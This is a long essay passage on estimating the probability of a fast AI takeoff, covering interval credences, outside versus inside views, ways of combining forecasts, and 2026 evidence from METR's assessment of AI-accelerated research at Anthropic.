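Someone who finds any single probability arbitrary can hold an interval credence, which is a range of probabilities. This precisely represents the kind of withholding in which a person's opinion is too vague for one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person's state of mind to a committee whose members each have a definite credence and update it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

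Suppose the members' credences in a fast takeoff range from 10% to 50%, and they learn something five times as probable if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. The lowest member's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or 36%, and the highest member's rise from 1:1 to 5:1, or 83%. The range widens from 40 percentage points to about 48. A second independent fact of the same strength narrows it to between 74% and 96%. The highest member's odds remain nine times the lowest member's throughout, because each fact multiplies both by the same amount.

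Evidence can also widen a range when the committee members disagree about what it means. Suppose a person's credence in a fast takeoff is 20%, and they are waiting to see whether a leading laboratory publishes its productivity figures. Some members of their committee think the laboratory is twice as likely to stay silent if a fast takeoff is coming (60% against 30%), because it would have something to hide. Others reverse the two figures, because they think a laboratory with good results would boast. If the laboratory stays silent, the person's credence changes from 20% to a range of 11% to 33%. If it publishes, the range is about 12% to 30%. Philosophers call this widening dilation. Some regard it as a defect in the theory, since the person knows beforehand that their credence will become less definite whatever the laboratory does.

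### Belief inertia

No amount of evidence can narrow the widest range, which contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1, even though adopting it might seem the purest way to withhold judgement. This resistance to evidence is called belief inertia. Suppose the person receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of a fast takeoff. A starting credence of 50% rises to 99.9%, but one of 1 in 100,000 rises only to about 1%, and one of 1 in a billion only to about 1 in a million. Every credence strictly between 0 and 1 can be reached from some lower starting credence in the range, so the updated range is as wide as the original.

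A person might choose the widest range because only that range treats every description of the cube factory alike. Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, proves that no range that stops short of 0 and 1 can do so. Suppose someone gives a range of 10% to 90% to each half of the possible edge lengths and to each quarter of the possible face areas. One committee member must give 90% to the smallest quarter, leaving 10% for the other three. But every member must give each quarter at least 10%, so those three need at least 30%.

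A range that isn't centred on 50% favours one side before any evidence arrives. A person who gives a fast takeoff 10% to 50% must give the alternative 50% to 90%, which favours the alternative. So nobody can treat every description alike and still learn from evidence. Bradley (2022) is more optimistic. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, he argues that inertia does not affect a large class of interval credences, and he offers a solution to a version of the factory puzzle.

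The statistician Peter Walley wasn't troubled by inertia, because he thought complete ignorance was a rather trivial state of mind that people shouldn't expect to be of much practical use, whereas a range covering nearly all probabilities can lead to reasonable conclusions. If the range runs from 1% to 99%, three independent facts with a likelihood ratio of 5 raise its lower end to 56%. If it starts at one in a million, the lower end needs nine such facts to pass 50%. The speed of learning therefore depends on where the person cuts the range off, and ignorance doesn't determine that cutoff, just as it doesn't determine a single probability.

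Vallinder argues that inertia threatens nearly all beliefs if people have to include every credence that their evidence leaves open. Before they have any evidence, they can rule out almost nothing, so they start with close to the widest range on almost every question, and later evidence never narrows it. He concludes that the choice of starting range must be largely subjective. That weakens one of the main complaints against single probabilities, that people choose them arbitrarily.

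### Joyce and Elga

The philosopher James Joyce defends ranges of probability because a precise credence can go beyond the evidence. Vallinder explains the argument with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, so the chance of drawing a black one is 50%. The second holds black and white marbles in unknown proportions. The third holds marbles of unknown colours. Someone who is indifferent between "black" and "not black" gives drawing a black marble from the third urn a probability of 1/2, but someone who is indifferent between the eleven basic English colour words gives it 1/11. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to give any single number for the second or third urn, because doing so means acting on information the person doesn't have.

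Joyce accepts that a precise probability can be right even when much is unknown. Suppose an urn contains coins of unknown bias, but for every coin that favours heads, another favours tails equally. Someone who draws a coin at random and tosses it should give heads 50%. They know the urn is symmetric, which is very different from not knowing of any asymmetry. Nobody has found a comparable symmetry in takeoff speeds.

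Defenders of single numbers reply that a precise credence can still reflect how much evidence is behind it. For example, two people might both give heads 50%, one after seeing a coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses and the other without ever seeing it tossed. If the next toss lands heads, the rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record moves the first person to 50.5% and the second to 67%. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the familiar coin. Both bets have the same expected value for someone who gives each a 50% chance of winning.

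Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have interval credences. His argument uses two bets, which here are about a fast takeoff:

- Bet A loses $10 if takeoff is fast and wins $15 if it isn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if takeoff is fast and loses $10 if it isn't.

A person hears about both bets in advance, decides whether to take A, and then immediately decides whether to take B, without learning anything new in between. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever happens. Someone with a single credence never makes that mistake, because A is worth taking if the credence is below 60%, B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and at least one of these is always true. If the person's credence is instead a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that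 of B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Neither bet is clearly good, so it seems reasonable to refuse A, and then it seems reasonable to refuse B.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this. The person could bet as if their credence were 45%, the midpoint of their range, but then they might as well have had a precise credence from the start. They could narrow their range to between 60% and 80% after refusing A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about AI. They could also plan to accept B after refusing A, or treat the two refusals as irrational together even though each is reasonable alone. Elga replies that B offers the same gains and losses whether or not the person has refused A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

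Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument was mistaken because it does not rule out one decision rule for people with ranges of probabilities. Someone who follows this rule always chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value, and will accept both bets if they think ahead. Other philosophers reject his standard of rationality. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that its assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, compares such choices to moral dilemmas and counts people's conflicting reactions to them as evidence for ranges.

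Even if Elga is right, his argument about the two bets doesn't support the principle of indifference. He says that several precise credences might be reasonable on the same evidence. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 5% probability and someone who gives it 70% would each accept at least one of the bets, so the argument doesn't settle which probability a person without direct evidence should have.

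### When the range straddles a threshold

Suppose a precaution costs 40 and would avoid a loss of 100 in a fast takeoff. By the earlier calculation, it is worth taking if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 40%. Someone who puts that chance between 10% and 50% expects to lose 40 if they take the precaution and between 10 and 50 if they don't.

The philosopher Isaac Levi allows any option that is best according to at least one credence in the range and meets further conditions that depend on the person's values. If those conditions rule out neither option, this person may take the precaution or skip it. Under the midpoint rule, they act as if their credence were 30% and skip it. Under the worst-case rule, they take the precaution because its certain cost of 40 is lower than the expected loss of 50 they could face without it.

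| Rule | Decision | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any option that is best at some credence in the range | Either | Can allow someone to refuse both of Elga's bets |
| Act on the midpoint | Skip the precaution | Requires the precision that the range was meant to avoid |
| Best worst-case expected value | Take the precaution | Can require paying to avoid information |

Walley favoured a more permissive rule, under which a person must reject an option only if some single alternative is better at every credence in the range. The two rules can differ when there is a third option. Suppose a half-measure costs 22 and avoids half the loss, so its total expected loss is 27 at a credence of 10% and 47 at 50%. It is never the best choice, because doing nothing is better below 44% and the full precaution is better above 36%. Levi's rule therefore excludes it. But it beats the full precaution at 10% and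 doing nothing at 50%, so Walley's rule allows it.

The silent laboratory example shows the drawback of the worst-case rule most clearly. Before any news, the person's credence is exactly 20%, so a ticket that costs 15 and pays 100 if takeoff is fast has an expected profit of 5. Whether the laboratory then publishes or stays silent, the bottom of their range becomes about 11% or 12%. The worst-case expected result is now a loss, so they will turn the ticket down. Knowing this beforehand, they should be willing to pay almost 5 to avoid hearing the news, which is odd for someone who lacks evidence.

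Each of these rules has some awkward results. Bradley defends interval credences in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, but he describes his conclusions about decisions as largely negative. He thinks choosing under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

### The cost of withholding

A person without direct evidence can coherently decline to give a single probability for a fast takeoff. But if they start with every probability between 0 and 1, they cannot expect evidence to change their mind, so they have to rule out some probabilities as too low or too high. Ignorance alone can't justify that decision, so they need other reasons, such as the record of past technologies or a model of AI research. They also still have to act when they face a choice.

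In the precaution example, taking the precaution loses an expected 30 if 10% was the better credence, and skipping it loses an expected 10 if 50% was better. A person with a range can't weigh these two errors by probability, because they have declined to say how probable each end of the range is. They need some further rule or preference to choose, and two people with the same range may choose differently.

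A wider range settles fewer decisions. A range of 10% to 50% settles every decision of this kind with a threshold below 10% or above 50%. If the person widens it to between 1% and 90% to be cautious, it no longer settles some of those decisions, such as whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile at any credence above 5%. Ranges about the effects of an action can be wide enough to leave every option open, and some people have argued from this that an impartial altruist can't justify preferring any action to any other. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Elga's paper, dismisses that argument because it depends on interval credences. Someone who keeps the intervals can avoid the conclusion only by narrowing them.

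## How much weight outside and inside views deserve

Someone who narrows their range using the record of past technologies may reach a very different range from someone who uses a model of AI research. A person who has looked at both has to decide how far to trust each. In 2008 Hanson wrote that outside views work better, and that people keep using inside views partly to show off what they know. The experiments behind this claim are about shopping, essays and student theses.

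### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case itself, such as a new novel's plot and author. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. They thought people give too little weight to distributional information even when they have it. One result is the planning fallacy, in which scientists and writers who have missed many deadlines still underestimate how long their next project will take.

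Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that a plan can fail in many ways. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. People who think through a plan step by step tend to underestimate this total. Adding time for delays rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their first estimate. They advised planners to ask how long similar projects usually take, without trying to work out how this one might go wrong.

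Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students for their best estimate of when they would hand in their theses, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as possible. On average, the best estimate was 34 days away and the worst case 49 days. Those who finished during the study took an average of 55 days. 30% of the students finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half by their worst-case date.

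In another of their studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past assignments, and 3% were about problems that might come up.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* summarizes an experiment on Christmas shopping which suggests that thinking about details can make a forecast worse. One group described exactly where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both finished about three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did.

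Yudkowsky fully accepts the outside view for ordinary projects. *Planning Fallacy* tells readers to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever is special about their own, even though the answer will sound "hideously long".

Another experiment by Buehler and colleagues is less favourable to the outside view. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students who first recalled when they usually finished assignments were still too optimistic. A third group also had to describe how they might finish the tutorial at their usual time, and this removed the bias. This group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, while the control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. But the third group's individual forecasts were no more accurate than the control group's. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8, because some students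 were now too pessimistic.

Students would have made worse forecasts if they had relied only on their own record. They remembered finishing about a day before their deadlines, but they finished the tutorial nearly four days early. A forecast from the record alone would have been about two and a half days too late on average, while the control group's forecasts were only 1.3 days too early. Even with familiar tasks and their own history to draw on, the average forecast was most accurate when students used their record to correct a plan.

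Predictions about takeoff may also err in a different direction. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when *someone else* would finish, they gave dates that were too late. Most people who wonder about takeoff speed are outsiders to AI laboratories, so these experiments give them no reason to think they will err towards a fast takeoff. A researcher planning to automate their own laboratory's work is more like the students who predicted when they would finish their own theses.

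### Draws from one barrel

Yudkowsky argues in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that the experiments justify the outside view only for similar cases. He imagines a researcher with records of about 160 assignments that students planned to finish eight to ten days early and finished one or two days early, and of another 121 cases in which thinking about the details made students more optimistic. When a new student says they will finish eight days early, the researcher can predict one day early and refuse to hear why this time will be different.

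The records of past assignments support the prediction. The 121 other cases support the separate decision to disregard the student's reasons, because they show that those reasons would make the forecast worse. Both inferences work because much the same forces produced all the assignments, which Yudkowsky compares to balls from one barrel.

Yudkowsky then looks at Hanson's projection from past growth modes in the same way. The doubling times of hunting, farming and industry are some evidence about what comes next, although he thinks the differences are too large for the projection to work. He finds no direct evidence for the second conclusion, that people who also think about how a self-improving AI would work will make worse forecasts. Nobody has tested this, and the only support comes from studies of students and shoppers, which he doubts apply to this case.

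Kahneman and Tversky partly agree with him. They describe some forecasting problems as "essentially unique", such as predicting in 1977 when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia, and write that an expert has to rely on singular information for these. But they also suggest making unique cases comparable by changing the quantity being predicted. For example, two very different products may have unrelated development costs but exceed their budgets by similar percentages, because planners make the same mistakes in both.

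For takeoff, this would mean asking how wrong past forecasts of technological change were, much as Hanson had suggested. The answer could show how much to discount an inside view, but it wouldn't provide another estimate of how long takeoff would last.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited evidence from a field closer to AI: the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and that experts committed to one big theory did particularly badly. An expert who understood the Soviet Union's weaknesses could in principle have used them to predict its collapse, but experts as a group did not use such insights well enough to improve their forecasts. Yudkowsky was not surprised that the experts did badly, because they had poor incentives, but he would distrust any model built after the events it predicted. Tetlock's results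 are a better reason than the shopping experiment to be modest about inside views of takeoff, but they came from a field with many comparable events, which made the simple models possible.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in the comments that the two views are ends of a continuum. In his account, a forecaster always groups cases using some abstraction, such as "assignment", "growth mode" or "self-improving system". Outside views mostly use abstractions based on surface features that have already proved useful. Inside views use more abstractions about internal workings and need longer chains of inference. He thought the important issue was how well grounded the abstractions are, and he questioned whether Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving" were grounded well enough.

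He had already said in 2008 that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and that people tend to neglect them, though he did not think outside views always win. He also thought two things can be usefully compared even if their causes aren't similar, because many abstractions that work in social science don't describe causes in detail.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky ranked precise causal models first, outside views based on many cases second, and imprecise causal reasoning third. He placed his argument about AI in the third group, the weak inside view, so by his ranking he can prefer it only if no good outside view of takeoff exists. Hanson accepted that comparisons get less useful as cases become more different, but saw no sharp point at which they become worthless. Yudkowsky thought farming and self-improving AI were so different that comparing them was worthless.

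Neither man has a test for how quickly a comparison loses value. Hanson's standard still helps a newcomer because it applies to both sides. Economists have measured output for a long time, but the idea that growth comes in modes rests on two or three transitions. "Intelligence" still has no agreed scale. Some inside views have moved towards Hanson's end of the continuum by using better-tested quantities, such as the returns to research effort, although nobody has tested these quantities at the speeds a fast takeoff would involve.

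The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view". In the dispute over takeoff alone, people have used it for a curve fitted to two million years of growth, a tally of failed prophecies and a count of sudden jumps in technology. The experiments with students support only the narrow method of predicting how someone will do on a task from how they did on very similar ones. They don't show that any of the other three methods works better than an inside view.

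The title of Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes another approach, combining several models and then adjusting the result. Someone who does this needn't pick one view over the other, but still has to choose weights and a rule for combining the estimates.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose a person estimates the chance of a fast takeoff at 2% using the outside view and 40% using the inside view. The simplest way to combine the estimates is to average them, which gives 21% if the weights are equal.

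Another rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 49 and 2 to 3 multiply to 2/147, or about 0.0136. Taking the square root gives odds of 0.117, a probability of about 10%. With unequal weights, each of the odds is raised to the power of its weight before they are multiplied.

| Weights (outside, inside) | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
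|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 21% | 10% |
| 60, 40 | 17% | 8% |
| 80, 20 | 10% | 4% |

The choice of rule for combining the two views matters about as much as the choice of weights. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives 21%. Changing the rule lowers this to 10%, as does keeping the rule but changing the weights to 80 and 20.

Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the two views is right and the person does not know which. The weight on each view is then the chance that it is right. If the inside view has a 20% chance of being right and implies a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, the combined probability is at least 8%, however small the outside estimate is.

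Using the geometric mean of the odds instead means assuming that each estimate is an imperfect reading of the same evidence, and that errors are best measured as ratios of odds. A very small estimate affects this mean much more than it affects the equally weighted average. If the outside estimate falls from 2% to 0.02%, the average only falls from 21% to 20%, but the geometric mean falls from 10% to about 1%. An estimate of zero would make the result zero. This is a problem when estimating the chance of a fast takeoff, because nobody knows the small probabilities that accurately. The tally of failed prophecies, for example, could justify either 1% or 0.1%.

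The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a reader judged the announcement that AI does most of a leading laboratory's research to be 60% probable if a fast takeoff lies ahead and 20% probable if not. The announcement would raise the outside estimate from 2% to about 6% and the inside estimate from 40% to 67%. The geometric mean would rise from 10% to 26%, the same result as applying Bayes' rule directly to the 10%. The equally weighted average would rise from 21% to 36%, but applying Bayes' rule to the 21% gives 44%.

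The average is too low because the weights should have changed too. The announcement had a 36% chance on the inside view and a 21% chance on the outside view, so it is also evidence for the inside view. The inside view's weight should rise from 50% to 63%, which raises the average to 44%. Someone who averages probabilities has to keep updating the weights, or they will learn too slowly.

Some people would rather treat the outside view as a prior and the inside view as evidence. To do that, they need to know the prior behind the inside estimate, which modellers rarely state. If a modeller started at 10% and reached 40%, the model's likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the outside estimate of 2% to 11%. If the modeller started at 50%, the same 40% is evidence *against* a fast takeoff and lowers the outside estimate to about 1.3%. Hanson saw no reason why a prior should correspond more to an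 outside view than to an inside view, and Kahneman and Tversky warn that distributional information is not the same as a Bayesian prior.

Kahneman and Tversky had a procedure of their own for setting the weights. The forecaster finds the average for a reference class, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, and then moves the estimate back towards the average according to how predictable such cases are. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The publisher thinks they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives a predictability of 0.6, so the corrected forecast is

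4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

Someone who could pick correctly only 60% of the time would have a predictability of 0.2. If the procedure applied to probabilities, it would give the outside view 80% of the weight and the inside view 20%, for a credence of about 10% in a fast takeoff. But the procedure was designed for quantities such as sales, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated it even for those. They also warned that people overestimate how predictable things are, partly because events look obvious in hindsight.

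Averaging probabilities seems the better rule for takeoff. The two estimates mostly come from rival accounts of AI, as one more product of human research or as a replacement for the researchers, and a person can be unsure which is true. However, the outside-view estimate of 2% is only an example. Hanson's growth modes are also an outside view, and they suggest something closer to 50% if AI starts a new mode. With that figure, the two views are close together, so the weights hardly matter.

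### What the 2008 debate can show about weights

If either the inside or the outside view has predicted AI better than the other, it should get more weight. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is an obvious place to look, because each relied heavily on one of the two and both made side predictions that people can now check.

In 2023 a reader of the published debate tried to score the two debaters. The reader searched about 700 pages of their writing and speech from 2008 to 2013 for disagreements on which strong evidence had since appeared. Using a single text made it harder to cherry-pick the best or worst predictions. For each disagreement, the reader asked whose view would have left a believer less surprised by what followed.

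Five of the disagreements seemed fairly clear:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Scored for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of brains? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
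| Will an improvement to one AI system spread to others? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or on better algorithms? | Computing power | Algorithms | Hanson |

On the last question, Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and the reader thought this computing power had been essential to nearly all the progress. Two further disagreements were too vague to score: how much AI would need people's accumulated knowledge, and whether a simple design could learn many different skills.

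The reader judged that Hanson had probably done a little better, though a reasonable person could call it a draw or a clear win for him. The reader also concluded that Hanson's policy of using concepts with a good predictive record had worked well. His predictions about sharing came from ordinary economics, in which a new technology starts out in many incompatible forms and later settles on a standard. Yudkowsky's prediction about computing power came from an account of how human brains evolved.

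Other readers disputed several of these judgements. One thought Yudkowsky had done better on the question about sharing knowledge, because developers mostly train each new system without reusing the old one. Others replied that researchers can merge two AI systems by averaging their internal settings, but accepted that this works well only if the systems started out the same. On computing power, one reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have got far on the machines they had if they had known today's ideas. Another thought Hanson's view implied that modern AI could not work at all, since he had expected each skill to need a lot of separate engineering. One reader added that if people still disagree about who was right after seeing the evidence, the predictions may have been too vague to be forecasts.

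Even if the score of three to two is right, it should change the weights only slightly. If the person with the better method wins 60% of such questions, that score favours Hanson's method by 1.5 to 1, which changes equal weights to 60% for his method and 40% for Yudkowsky's. In the earlier example, the average falls from 21% to 17%. If the disputed call about sharing knowledge went to Yudkowsky, the weights would be reversed and the average would be about 25%. The five questions are also not independent, since the two about sharing are nearly the same.

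It is also hard to tell which method each prediction tests. Hanson based his hopes for Cyc on a theory about what AI lacks, which is an inside view. None of the five questions was about how long a takeoff lasts. If Hanson's predictions did better, that would not clearly support a gradual takeoff, because he projects a world economy that doubles every few weeks. His success on sharing is better evidence against one AI suddenly outgrowing all the others than against a fast takeoff.

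Track records on AI can rule out extreme weights, such as ignoring the inside or outside view altogether, but they can't be used to choose between a 50/50 and an 80/20 split. A larger set of scored forecasts about the pace of AI research would narrow the range further, provided that the forecasters had agreed beforehand on what would count as success.

### Why informed people still disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled them as claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They then marked where optimistic and pessimistic arguments conflicted. A conflict counted as a root disagreement if it would remain after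 the others were settled.

The comparison covered about 9,200 pairs of arguments about the risk of human extinction, and 82% of the pairs had conclusions that contradicted each other. Of the root disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values, even though present facts made up 39% of the premises. An earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to causes and forecasts, and it produced little agreement.

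One pair of speakers disagreed about whether AI capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, a question very close to that of takeoff speed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with defences improving alongside it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. In the analysis, this question was one root of their dispute, and four of their other disagreements depended on it. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

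The two sides of the debate about AI and jobs mostly accept the same history but disagree about whether it still applies, a question that also divides outside and inside views. Optimists point out that new technologies have created jobs to replace the ones they destroyed. Pessimists answer that AI automates thinking itself, so the old pattern won't hold. Forecasts made up 19% of the premises in this debate but 48% of the root disagreements.

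These results describe what podcast guests said, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their views. Language models extracted the arguments and did most of the comparing. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the comparisons. Still, the small share of factual disputes fits the argument over takeoff, where Hanson and Yudkowsky hardly disagreed about the history of farming.

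Koçak and colleagues suggest that accumulating evidence can settle forecasts and that research can narrow disputes about causes. For takeoff, the most useful evidence would show whether AI research still progresses as it did when people did all of it. The outside view deserves more weight if the pace stays on its old trend as AI systems take over more of the work, and the inside view deserves more if the pace rises with AI's share of the work.

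## How much evidence there is in late 2026

By November 2026, outsiders could read measurements of how AI was changing the pace of research inside a leading AI company. This evidence is still indirect but far better than what earlier forecasters had.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with key employees. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, lists other material METR saw, including headcounts, counts of code changes and internal surveys. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

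METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which most tests have a clear goal and an answer that a grader can check. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article that reproduces METR's chart, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR put the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the past year brought about as much progress as the previous two. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

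From this and other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That figure would be 1.24 if the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.6 if it is 3 times.

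The AI systems mostly assist human researchers. Employees told METR that fully autonomous work contributes less, though there are signs that it will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the finding by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR therefore measured an early stage of the feedback loop, in which people still do the most important work.

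### How far a doubled pace favours a fast takeoff

A doubled pace is compatible with both a fast and a gradual takeoff, and Christiano's gradual scenario included a doubled pace. Suppose a reader thinks a finding like METR's had a 60% chance of appearing by now if a fast takeoff lies ahead, and 40% if a gradual one does. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 20% credence in a fast takeoff to about 27%.

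The finding is much stronger evidence against the view that AI tools would barely speed up research. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Someone who underestimated the speed-up should revise their forecast of when advanced AI will arrive more than their view of takeoff speed.

The pace of AI progress had also nearly doubled once before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A further Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Because this speedup coincided with a change in the kind of model companies were building,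 a gradualist can cite it as a near-doubling that needed no feedback loop.

METR also lists the possibility that its baseline is too low because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace would have been 20 points a year instead of 15, the rise to 29 is an increase of 45% rather than 93%.

A ratio between two average rates doesn't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising. In the feedback model, even a loop that fizzles can start with a single rise, while a self-sustaining one keeps raising the pace. METR cites signs that some growth rates have recently risen further as one reason its estimate may be too low. If those signs hold up, they are better evidence for a fast takeoff than the doubling is.

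#### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. They had given half that figure for an earlier model a few months before.

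METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort, and a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. It said its own earlier research had shown that answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated.

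Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

These figures can be compared with the feedback model, in which the pace of progress rises with research effort to the power *a*. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by doubling research effort, *a* is about 0.78. If effort has really risen 12-fold, *a* is only about 0.22:

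12^0.22 ≈ 1.7

The comparison is rough, because the polls describe October and the index averages a whole year. But the loop sustains itself only if *a* is larger than *b*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and *b* could easily exceed 0.22. A person who believes both the employees' 12 and METR's doubling therefore has some evidence against a fast takeoff. It is more likely, though, that the estimate of *a* is low because employees overestimate their productivity.

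#### Bottlenecks

METR also looked for anything that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the subject had changed several times during the assessment.

This finding is more relevant to takeoff speed than the doubling is, because the need for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the loop to stall. The earlier calculation from Tadepalli's 49% used a 50% chance that computing power would not block the loop, which gave a 17% chance of a fast takeoff. Raising that 50% to 65% makes the total 20%. A larger change would be hard to justify, because METR's finding covers one year at a company where people lead the research, and is weak evidence of what would happen if millions of AI researchers had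 to share the same chips.

### Relying on evidence that outsiders can't see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the details behind the claim about training compute. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

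The earlier example of a laboratory's announcement shows how much this can matter. The announcement was 60% probable if a fast takeoff lay ahead and 20% probable if it didn't, and it raised a reader's credence in a fast takeoff from 20% to 43%. Suppose a reader who trusts METR's report completely would assign it the same two probabilities, which treats it as stronger evidence than the figures above do.

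Now suppose there is an even chance that the report would read this way whichever scenario is true, perhaps because Anthropic chose what METR saw. The probability of the report under each scenario becomes:

Fast: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

Gradual: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

If there is an even chance that the report is uninformative, the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 4/3, and the reader's credence rises only from 20% to 25%. Even a one in ten chance that it is uninformative lowers the result from 43% to 36%. With the more cautious figures of 60% and 40%, an even chance of an uninformative report leaves the reader's credence almost unchanged, at about 22%.

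An even chance seems too pessimistic. METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and its team did not set out expecting to find an acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that a second METR review, also published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company that wanted to look as fast as possible would be unlikely to understate its acceleration. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and could gain from a reputation for rapid progress. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models.

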